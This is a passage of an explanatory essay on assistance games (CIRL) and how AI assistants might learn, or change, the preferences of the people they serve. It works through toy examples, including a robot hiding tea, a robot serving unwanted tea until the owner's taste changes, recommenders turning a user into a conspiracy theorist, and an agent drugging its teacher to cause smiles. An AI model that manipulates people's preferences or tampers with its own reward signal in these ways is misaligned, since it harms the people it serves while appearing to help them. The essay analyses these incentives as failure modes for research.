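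Even where the method works, it removes only the incentive to manipulate people's preferences. One commenter on the post imagines a website that suggests five articles in turn and is designed to get as many clicks as possible. A reader has a 50% chance of following each link to an article about cats, and stops at the first link they don't follow. They have only a 40% chance of following the first link to an article about pandas, but anyone who reads one panda article will click on all the rest. Five panda articles therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat articles just under 1. An algorithm that ignores its effect on the reader's tastes chooses cats. But if every available article would change the reader's opinions, the algorithm will change them whatever it chooses.

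### Where CIRL belongs

A CIRL game meets the stronger condition by construction. If θ counts as part of the environment, η can assign to each environment the reward function that its θ describes, and the human's actions are only evidence of which environment it is. θ is drawn before the first move, and this fixes the reward function, as the parents' agreement does in the career example.

Armstrong's 2017 post prompted a discussion of whether it is realistic to treat human values as fixed from the start. One participant imagined Russell and Hadfield-Menell defending CIRL by saying that a learner should of course treat human values as a fact settled by the initial state, since the alternatives have obvious problems. A pessimist would reply that people's ultimate values don't exist yet, because people construct them by reflecting, so a model that assumes they already exist will learn the wrong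 ones. Another participant thought that values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain is running, and asked why anyone should care about the result of a long reflection unless they already valued it.

The discussion then distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time now, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. Narrow values plausibly exist from the start, but ambitious ones may not, or may not be detailed enough to act on. If so, assuming a fixed θ is safer for a robot that makes breakfast than for one that plans the distant future. Armstrong himself considered CIRL "bias free in principle, but not in practice".

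An agent whose learning is uninfluenceable can still have a motive to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change this reward function, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The condition restricts how an agent learns its reward function but not what that function rewards. Similarly, the CIRL robot that hid the tea from its sleepy owner gained by limiting her choices, although it could not change θ.

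The same commenter worries about agents whose priors wrongly rule out influence. Uninfluenceability is defined relative to the prior, so such an agent's learning process can count as uninfluenceable even when the agent's actions affect what it learns. Suppose the child is sure that the parents agree, but the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child has no reason to prefer asking either, asks the father because he is nearer, and becomes a doctor without learning that the choice of parent determined the answer. A CIRL robot is in the same position if it gives its owner free tea for a month and she comes to prefer it. Since its model rules out any change in θ, it will take her new habit as evidence about what she wanted all along.

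## Can changing preferences be treated as one fixed parameter?

Supporters of CIRL can argue that many apparent changes in preference reflect a constant preference that was described too crudely. If a robot's owner develops a taste for tea, the robot may be right to treat this as evidence of what she wanted all along, since she may only ever have drunk bad tea. Similarly, a description of her taste for coffee may have left out that it ends at noon. How well this argument works depends on whether she is learning about her tastes, her tastes are shifting, or she never had a complete set of preferences.

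### Finding out what she likes

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone who is still discovering her own preferences. In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. A random draw fixes those averages before the first round. In the assistive version, the human asks for an option, the robot provides either that option or another, and she experiences the reward. The robot sees her requests but not the rewards. As in CIRL, θ is fixed, but here the human doesn't know it at the start.

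If a person knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, a robot can give her whatever she has requested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however many rounds they play. The same robot can fail forever when she is still learning what she likes. Suppose the breakfast robot's owner would enjoy coffee more than tea, but her first cup of coffee is burnt. She starts asking for tea, tea becomes her most frequent request, and the robot never serves coffee again. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the human asks most often for whatever has been best so far. The robot makes her retry every option at ever longer intervals and otherwise follows her most frequent request, and its average loss per round then shrinks to zero.

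They also trained neural networks to assist simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid 1 or 0. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

| How the human chooses | Robot that models her learning correctly | Robot that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| The best option so far, or a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| The same again after a 1, a random other option after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
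| Each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might be very good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, because a robot can always do as well as the human by copying her requests.

The second strategy in the table is poor on its own, because she keeps abandoning good options after one bad result. With the robot's help, she lost 3.5 points compared with always having the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided learner. The robot can infer from her next request exactly whether she enjoyed the last thing it gave her, so it can do the learning for both of them. Across strategies, the more information her early requests carried about the best option, the less the assisted team lost.

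In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting and letting her act. It first gave her a range of options to try, watched what she picked, and then provided what it judged best. This robot deliberately changed what she asked for. But its score depended on rewards fixed before it acted, so it gained by giving her useful experience, not by making her want something easier to provide.

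A person who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes two actions that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes. But if a learner tends to repeat an action after it gives her an apple, the observer can infer that she likes apples. The observer does this by working out, for each possible θ, how much the learner would have enjoyed each outcome and how that would have changed her next choice.

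Giles and Chan tested this on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. Learners were more informative than experts when the simulated people chose fairly erratically, but less informative when they chose more consistently. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert had barely raised the probability of the true reward function above its initial 4%. An observer that knew the person was learning, but had one detail of the learning method wrong, often reached 20% or more. These experiments, like those of Chan and colleagues, involved no real people.

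A learner's choices may not reveal all her preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that the learner's average loss approaches zero over time. They prove that an observer can then learn her favourite action but, in general, nothing more. Someone who always drinks coffee may dislike everything else or like everything equally. The observer can recover the full reward function if the learner also picks worse options at rates that reflect their value and her own estimates become accurate over time. Until her estimates are accurate, her choices reflect what she currently believes. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover those beliefs. They say that, without further information, her actions reveal nothing else about rewards.

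Treating changing preferences as one fixed parameter is a problem if the robot controls the person's experience. Suppose 90% of coffee drinkers who receive free tea for a month keep asking for tea afterwards. A robot that can explain this only as learning will conclude that 90% of coffee drinkers preferred tea all along without knowing it. If it can make either one pot of coffee or three of tea, it will calculate an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for tea and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for coffee, so it will give the free tea to every coffee drinker. This helps them if the month reveals a taste they already had, but if the month creates the taste, the robot is changing people's preferences on a large scale while concluding that it is helping them discover what they like.

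Some robotics research distinguishes changes in what a person wants from changes in what she knows. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) includes simulations in which the user already understands how a robot arm moves, but the robot can change her objective, such as which tray she wants to put an object on.

### Preferences on a timetable

Tastes can also change without anyone learning anything. The owner may want coffee on workdays, herbal tea at weekends and neither when she has a cold. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows for this by giving each round its own parameter, θ⁽ᵗ⁾. The whole sequence θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ is fixed before play begins. In each round, the human sees the current θ⁽ᵗ⁾ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Unlike a CIRL robot, this assistant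 sees the reward.

The paper measures success by "assistance regret":

α · max Σₜ r(π_H*, π_A*; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σₜ r(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾; θ⁽ᵗ⁾)

The first sum is what she and the assistant would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. One policy sets how she signals each preference, and the other sets how the assistant answers each signal. The second sum is what they actually earned. The number α sets how much of the first sum they have to match.

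The main theorem gives efficient learning methods for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The human and assistant earn on average at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a change of plan. The human also has to follow an algorithm, in which she works out a good plan for both of them from her past preferences and changes it rarely. The assistant separately learns how to answer each of her actions and adapts when she changes the plan.

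No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Suppose the owner has three signals and hundreds of possible cravings, and each breakfast satisfies some of the cravings. The assistant has to choose three breakfasts that together satisfy as many cravings as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the maximum is NP-hard.

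In this game, the owner's preferences can change every morning, but the whole list of them is fixed before play, so it could be treated as one parameter, θ. On any given day, she needs to know only that day's preference. Treating the list as fixed requires that no entry dep
end on what happened in earlier rounds.

An appendix to the paper drops this condition and lets nature choose each preference after seeing the history of play. Suppose the owner may want coffee, tea or juice but can signal only by knocking once or twice, and the assistant scores 1 for serving the right drink. To get coffee right more than half the time, the assistant must answer one of the signals with coffee more than half the time. To do the same for tea, it must answer the other signal with tea more than half the time. It will then serve juice less than half the time whichever signal she gives, so nature makes her want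 juice. However the two learn, there is always some drink that they will get right at most half the time. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common drinks would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. They therefore score at least a sixth of a point less per round than that code, on average, however many rounds they play.

In general, with N possible preferences and one signal too few, the total regret is at least

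(N − 2)T / 2N

This bound is for α = 1. With three drinks, it doesn't rule out the 63% guarantee, because 63% of two-thirds is only 0.42 and the pair might still earn a half. With five drinks and four signals, the best fixed code is right at least four-fifths of the time. Since 63% of that is slightly more than a half, the weaker guarantee fails as well.

The proof assumes an opponent who picks whichever preference the pair handles worst, but people's tastes don't change that way. Someone who gradually gets used to tea responds to the past in a predictable way, and the theorem doesn't rule out good assistance for her. The failure in the proof is one of communication. The assistant never gains by changing the person's preferences, and each round is a separate game, so today's breakfast doesn't affect the state of the kitchen tomorrow.

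Assistance regret would also be a poor measure of an assistant's influence on preferences, because it compares policies on the sequence of preferences that actually occurred. Suppose an assistant served tea to a coffee drinker until she came to want it, and correctly served tea from then on. Its regret would stop growing on the day she changed, and its average regret would fall towards zero. Regret would not account for what she would have wanted if the assistant had served coffee.

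### Preferences nobody has worked out

Learners and people with changeable tastes still have a definite preference at any given time, whether they know it or not. Armstrong doubts that this is true of people in general. In *Learning known information when the information is not*, he contrasts a human who knows her true reward function with one who has only a collection of partial models, each containing clear preferences. The second human's words and concepts work well in ordinary situations, and her stated preferences are a simplified version of whichever model she has in mind. A complete reward function would have to be constructed from these partial models.

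Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what she really wants. She answers "money" and, when asked, says she is sure. If the AI assumes that she knows her reward function, it takes her confirmation as final and starts maximising money. If it assumes that she has only partial models, it keeps asking questions, such as whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her. It may still reach a bad answer, but it will at least have investigated. Armstrong considers the usual assumption, that people know their reward function, harmless in many circumstances but disastrous if pushed to the extreme.

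Adding noise to the model of the human doesn't fix this. Suppose the robot thinks money and friendship are equally likely to be her real goal, and that each of her answers has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. One answer of "money" raises its confidence to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.7%. But if both answers come from the same simplified picture of her life, the second should leave its confidence at 95%.

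A defender of CIRL could redefine θ as whatever a good process of reflection would produce from the human's present attitudes. Armstrong's research agenda has a similar aim. As the Future of Life Institute (2019) summarises it, the AI would identify a person's partial preferences and synthesise them into an "adequate" utility function, using assumptions and a method that people had built in. If the method and its inputs are both fixed, so is the result. The robot then can't change θ, but this gives up the premise that the human knows θ. She can't teach it to the robot because nobody has carried out the process that would produce it.

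The method also has to specify which questions to ask and in what order. Suppose the owner has never thought about drinking coffee after dinner. If the robot first mentions the taste, she says yes, and if it first mentions sleep, she says no. If θ already existed, a leading question would only distort the evidence about it. Because she has not yet formed a preference, a robot that may choose the order helps decide what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the further difficulty that some human values may be incommensurable. In that case, even a careful synthesis might depend on an invented weighting of taste against sleep.

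In the comments on Armstrong's 2016 post about CIRL, Christiano described a more modest goal, which he attributed to Russell, though he warned that he might have misunderstood Russell's view. A robot could learn people's preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions, then deliberate in a way they endorse, without having to infer their views on population ethics, for example, directly. Wei Dai worried that people don't explicitly know how to find out what their values are, and that perhaps most mistakenly think they know them. He expected moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit much from AI, because people understand so little about how they do it.

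### Who sets the date

A fixed parameter can describe any change in preferences that the robot's actions don't affect. Suppose the robot serves breakfast on 100 mornings and scores 1 for coffee when its owner wants coffee, 3 for tea when she wants tea, and 0 for the wrong drink. She will switch from coffee to tea on the 51st morning. The robot's best plan is to serve coffee for the first 50 mornings and tea for the last 50, which scores 200. It would score more if she switched sooner, but it can't change the date.

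Now suppose she will switch only after 30 consecutive mornings of tea. If the robot always serves coffee, it scores 100. If it always serves tea, it scores nothing for the first 30 mornings and 3 for each of the other 70, for a total of 210. To maximize its score, the robot therefore serves her tea she doesn't want for 30 mornings so that she will come to prefer it.

One could write her preferences as one of Armstrong's compound rewards, or add her habit to the state of the game, but the robot would still decide whether and when she switches. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that methods assuming static preferences may implicitly reward AI systems for this kind of influence. Under her original preferences, the robot would score zero instead of 210, because it never served her coffee.

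## If preferences change, which ones should the assistant serve?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original CIRL paper, thinks machines that change people's preferences are already a danger. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the algorithms that select content on social media, which are typically rewarded for clicks. Russell argues that such an algorithm gets more clicks by making users easier to predict than by learning what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

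Russell presents this as a description of real systems, but it is mostly an argument about what a reward for clicks encourages. Five years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* still treated it as an open question whether commercial recommender systems had learned harmful ways of influencing people over the long term.

A CIRL robot is rewarded for satisfying the person's preferences, not for getting clicks, but if those preferences can change, someone has to decide which ones count. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, reports that he asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B. The breakfast robot's owner, who prefers coffee, would be worse off by her present standards if she came to prefer tea, because she would then drink tea when she could have had coffee.

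Russell expects governments eventually to prohibit software that consistently manipulates preferences, yet he also wants to change preferences on purpose. He worries that people will let machines run civilisation and forget how to run it themselves, since people have little reason to spend years learning skills that machines already have. Well-designed machines might insist that people stay in charge, but short-sighted people might disagree. He proposes a cultural movement towards autonomy and ability, which would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale", perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. Those machines would need a way to distinguish this engineering from the kind he condemns on social media.

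### Reward functions that move

Russell returned to the problem in 2024 with Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan and Anca Dragan. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey, and even less clear when the assistant caused the change in her preferences. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up sincerely content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

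Their model is the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The symbols mean much the same as in CIRL, except that A covers only the AI's actions and R_θ is the reward function that goes with θ. The important change is in the transition probabilities, which now cover θ as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A person's θ can therefore change from one step to the next, and the AI's action can affect how it changes. θ is also defined more broadly here, as the person's whole "cognitive state", which includes any beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates what the AI does.

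In this model, the AI knows every reward function the person might have and how each of its actions would affect her, so it has nothing to infer. That is unrealistic, but Carroll and colleagues think it strengthens their conclusion, because any difficulty that remains can't be due to uncertainty about what people want, which CIRL was designed to deal with.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The person's possible selves then disagree about what the AI should do, and the model alone gives no way to decide which of them is right.

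In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he has his ordinary views at the next step. His two selves score the AI's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The other Bob wants it always to do so. A recommender system that learns from clicks records each reaction at the time, so in effect it scores every step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

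Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). With two steps, showing conspiracy theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist, as it does at every longer horizon.

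If ordinary Bob's −100 seems too small because he should object more strongly the longer the conversion will last, he could raise it, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers, and so on without end.

Another example is harder for defenders of real-time reward to dismiss, because both selves agree:

| | Leave alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

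Each self would rather the AI left it alone. Over ten steps, always leaving the person alone earns 50. Influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so the AI chooses that. The total is higher because the influenced self gives everything a higher score. Adding up the scores makes sense only if both selves use the same scale, and Armstrong had already pointed out that behaviour doesn't reveal whether they do.

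### Loyalty to the original preferences

The AI could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out with his ordinary views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again from time to time may not help, since he will probably say he is happy as he is. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns even if he would later have come to question them.

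An AI loyal to someone's original preferences can still have reason to change them, as a case adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows. A man, also named Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and each further step of that life will be worth −10 to him.

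An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences will turn him into a poet and keep him one, giving him new preferences to satisfy the old ones. It would do this even if his later self scored being a poet at −1,000 a step, because it ignores those scores. Serving someone's original preferences can therefore be arbitrarily bad for the person they become.

### Long horizons and short ones

Whether an AI has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if

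P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

A policy influences a person if it changes the odds of the different ways their preferences could develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense.

This definition includes side effects, which the causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* leave out. Suppose designers reward an AI only for acting as randomly as possible. People's preferences play no part in its reward, but if its random behaviour changes those preferences, the objective still counts as creating an incentive. The definition also requires a clear meaning for "doing nothing". For a social media feed, researchers have used posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all as the baseline.

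Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward in a simple class of DR-MDPs. The world is finite and deterministic, and the person has two possible reward functions. The switch from the original to the other is permanent and requires a particular action by the AI. If the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person whenever the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the switch is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

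The robot that served 30 mornings of unwanted tea fits this pattern if its owner never goes back to coffee. Over H mornings, always serving coffee earns H and always serving tea earns 3(H − 30), so tea earns more if H is greater than 45. The robot would therefore change her taste if it planned two months ahead, but not if it planned only one.

Shortening the horizon therefore removes influence that takes too long to carry out or to produce a net gain in reward. But it can also encourage influence whose drawbacks come late. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward than ordinary news at first, but leaves the reader disillusioned and less rewarding to serve afterwards. A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead chooses news except at the last step, when there is no later reward to lose.

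YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing the person is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. With influence, the person gives a reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the rewards are a small fraction, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The long-run average is 1 either way, so the theorem doesn't apply.

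Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the session, which depends partly on what the system recommends next. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

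### Eight objectives

No choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence, so Carroll and colleagues turned to the objective itself. They compared eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | What it scores | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences held at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people into selves who give higher scores |
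| Final reward | Every step by the preferences held at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Gives the AI a free hand, since only the self it has produced will judge it |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences held at the start | The AI seems to have no reason to change them | Locks preferences in, or changes them anyway, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Allows for normal development | Can still reward influence, and gives up on helping people develop in better ways |
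| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the natural development of preferences unchanged | Rules out influence completely | Often leaves the AI with little to do |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present preferences | The AI can't plan to exploit later preferences | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Works well if they choose well | They may choose badly, and the AI may still move the person away from those preferences |
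| ParetoUD | Requires an outcome that every possible self considers at least as good as inaction | Harms no self | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts objective resembles the counterfactual learning that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues proposed, because both refer to what would have happened under a default policy. The objective doesn't help Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

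The optimal policies in the three main examples are as follows, assuming that Bob starts with his ordinary views and the AI plans at least three steps ahead where the objective allows it:

| Objective | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Clickbait or news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | News until the last step |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | News |
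| Initial | No | Yes | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | News |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen |
| ParetoUD | No | No | News |

Final reward is the worst for Bob. It makes converting him worthwhile even with a horizon of one step, because the conspiracy theorist's 100 then competes with ordinary Bob's 10. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid bad results in all three cases, and they do it by choosing the default action every time. (Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in the clickbait case.)

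ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ scores it. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This never requires comparing one self's scores with another's. It allows some influence, too. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The future cook would rather have cooked and the future teacher would rather have taught, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

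Bob's case has no such agreement. His ordinary self rejects any policy that shows him conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction. Under the test, every self the person could become under some policy also has a veto, even if the AI would never in fact produce that self, so an AI is allowed to do less for someone it could change in more ways.

Carroll and colleagues also match existing training methods to these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, and learning a person's preferences once and then optimising for them comes closest to initial reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare finished answers, and the chatbot is trained to produce the kind they choose. RLHF resembles final reward if reading an answer can change the reader's mind word by word, or myopic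 reward if each complete answer counts as one step.

These matches depend on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's state of mind from what it observes. Without them, the learned reward would be a mix of different people's views at different times. The examples are also tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in them because they seemed plausible. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

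### Adding the person's state of mind to the model

Designers could try to avoid the choice by treating θ as part of the state of the world. There would then be a single reward function,

R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

which takes the person's state of mind into account, and the model would be an ordinary MDP again. But the designers would still have to fill in the numbers. Suppose ordinary Bob sees a conspiracy theory and comes away believing it. The views he held before the step make it worth −100, and the views he holds after it make it worth +100. Always using the earlier views turns the function into real-time reward, which converts him. If the designers don't specify which views to use, they are back where they started.

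Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary MDP can express any objective someone chooses. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero until the end, when the AI receives the objective's score for the whole history. So a fixed reward function is always available, as Armstrong's compound rewards suggested, but only after someone has decided how to weigh the person's different selves. A CIRL robot could try to learn this weighting from the human, as long as she had a settled view about it.

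The numbers in the model also don't determine which preferences the assistant should serve. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired.

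Diana's rewards and transition probabilities are exactly the same as Bob's. Yet many people would side with ordinary Bob over the conspiracy theorist, but with energetic Diana over the tired one. No rule that looks only at the rewards and transition probabilities can do both. An assistant that serves initial rewards leaves both Bob and Diana alone, and one that serves final rewards pushes both to change. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model must have left out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could get people to express every relevant consideration as rewards. Diana's case is also less clear than it looks, since she may have good reason to want some rest.

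### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for people planning their own lives. Parfit discussed a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to act on one's current aims, without giving special weight to later ones. This is close to the initial reward objective. He also discussed a "self-interest theory", on which one should do what is best for oneself in the long run, even if it conflicts with what one wants now. It is less clear which objective matches this theory, because "best in the long run" could mean several things. For example, Derek's later misery might count against becoming a poet, or his achievement might count in favour.

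Judging a life as a whole, from no particular moment in it, might settle such conflicts. Parfit thought this was impossible in practice, because people always judge from some point within their lives. The eight objectives are attempts at such a judgement, and they conflict even when the assistant has a record of all of someone's preferences.

L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard argue that there is no rational basis at all for decisions that change the self. Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. Suppose Bob gives a weight of w to his possible future as a conspiracy theorist and 1 − w to his ordinary self. Per step, the two policies are then worth:

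- always show conspiracy theories: −100(1 − w) + 100w
- never show them: 10(1 − w) − 100w

Showing them scores higher if w is above 11/31, or about 35%. With equal weights, the assistant would therefore convert Bob as well as get Diana off the couch. To protect Bob and still nudge Diana, someone would have to give energetic Diana more weight than the conspiracy theorist Bob would become, and the reasons for doing so would have to come from outside the utilities.

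Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward but raise two problems. If Bob reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities. Ordinary Bob assigns −100 to seeing conspiracy theories even if he becomes a happy believer in them, and that value may already reflect how little he cares about that future self's opinion.

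A similar debate concerns nudges, which are attempts by governments and other institutions to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. That would protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to AI policies with many steps.

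### Serving something other than preferences

People often help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of how to weigh earlier wishes against later ones. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could also make acceptable trade-offs, even if no policy is optimal in every sense. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two co-authors go further and argue that preferences depend too much on time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, it should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and more specialised systems should meet standards suited to their own tasks. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

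This could separate the two cases that the reward numbers don't distinguish. A personal trainer's job includes urging reluctant people to exercise, but a news service shouldn't convert its readers to conspiracy theories, even if they would be grateful. It also changes what the AI has to learn. On this view, people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so an assistant should consider why Alice wanted to avoid fast food as well as which request came last.

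Under this proposal, the difficulty becomes deciding what the standards should be. Good human assistants might disagree about whether to hold Alice to her earlier instruction, and people who negotiate a standard will bring their own changeable preferences to the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument.

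*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers and colleagues, takes a different route. Their assistant never estimates what the person wants. It tries to give her as much control over the future as possible, by maximising her "effective empowerment":

𝔼[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜᴴ is the human's action at time t, s⁺ is the state of the world at a randomly chosen later time, and I is mutual information, which measures how much her action reveals about that later state. Suppose the breakfast robot's owner reaches for coffee or tea equally often. If both tins are in front of her, her choice determines what she drinks, and the mutual information between the two is one bit. If the robot has hidden the tea, she drinks coffee whatever she reaches for, and the mutual information is zero. The CIRL robot gained half a point by hiding the tea from its sleepy owner, but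 this robot would leave the tea where she can reach it.

Myers and colleagues prove that more empowerment guarantees more reward if the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and the person's goals are equally likely to lie anywhere in the space of possible goals. The guarantee is a lower bound on the average reward across all those goals, so it doesn't ensure any reward for a particular person. The method did better than earlier ones on simple benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

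An assistant that never infers a reward function can't misjudge one, but it could still have a reason to change people. Effective empowerment depends on how the person behaves. In the example above, someone who always chooses coffee has an effective empowerment of zero because her action never varies. If the robot could change her habit so that she chose coffee on some mornings and tea on others, its score would rise.

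Empowerment also does not settle what the assistant should do for Alice. She asked it to take an option away from her, but an assistant that maximised her control over the future would have a reason to keep the fast food within reach.

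## What have experiments with trained assistants shown?

Most of the failures described so far come from small games whose designers chose the numbers. Experiments with trained systems and real people can show which of these failures happen in practice, but the experiments differ in what they measure. Suppose the breakfast robot's owner rates its service every morning. If the robot earns a good rating by hiding the burnt toast, it has gamed her feedback. If it gets her to say she prefers tea when she doesn't, it has changed what she says. If it causes her to prefer tea, it has changed what she wants, and only this last kind of result directly tests the assumption that θ is fixed.

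### Building a house from a hidden plan

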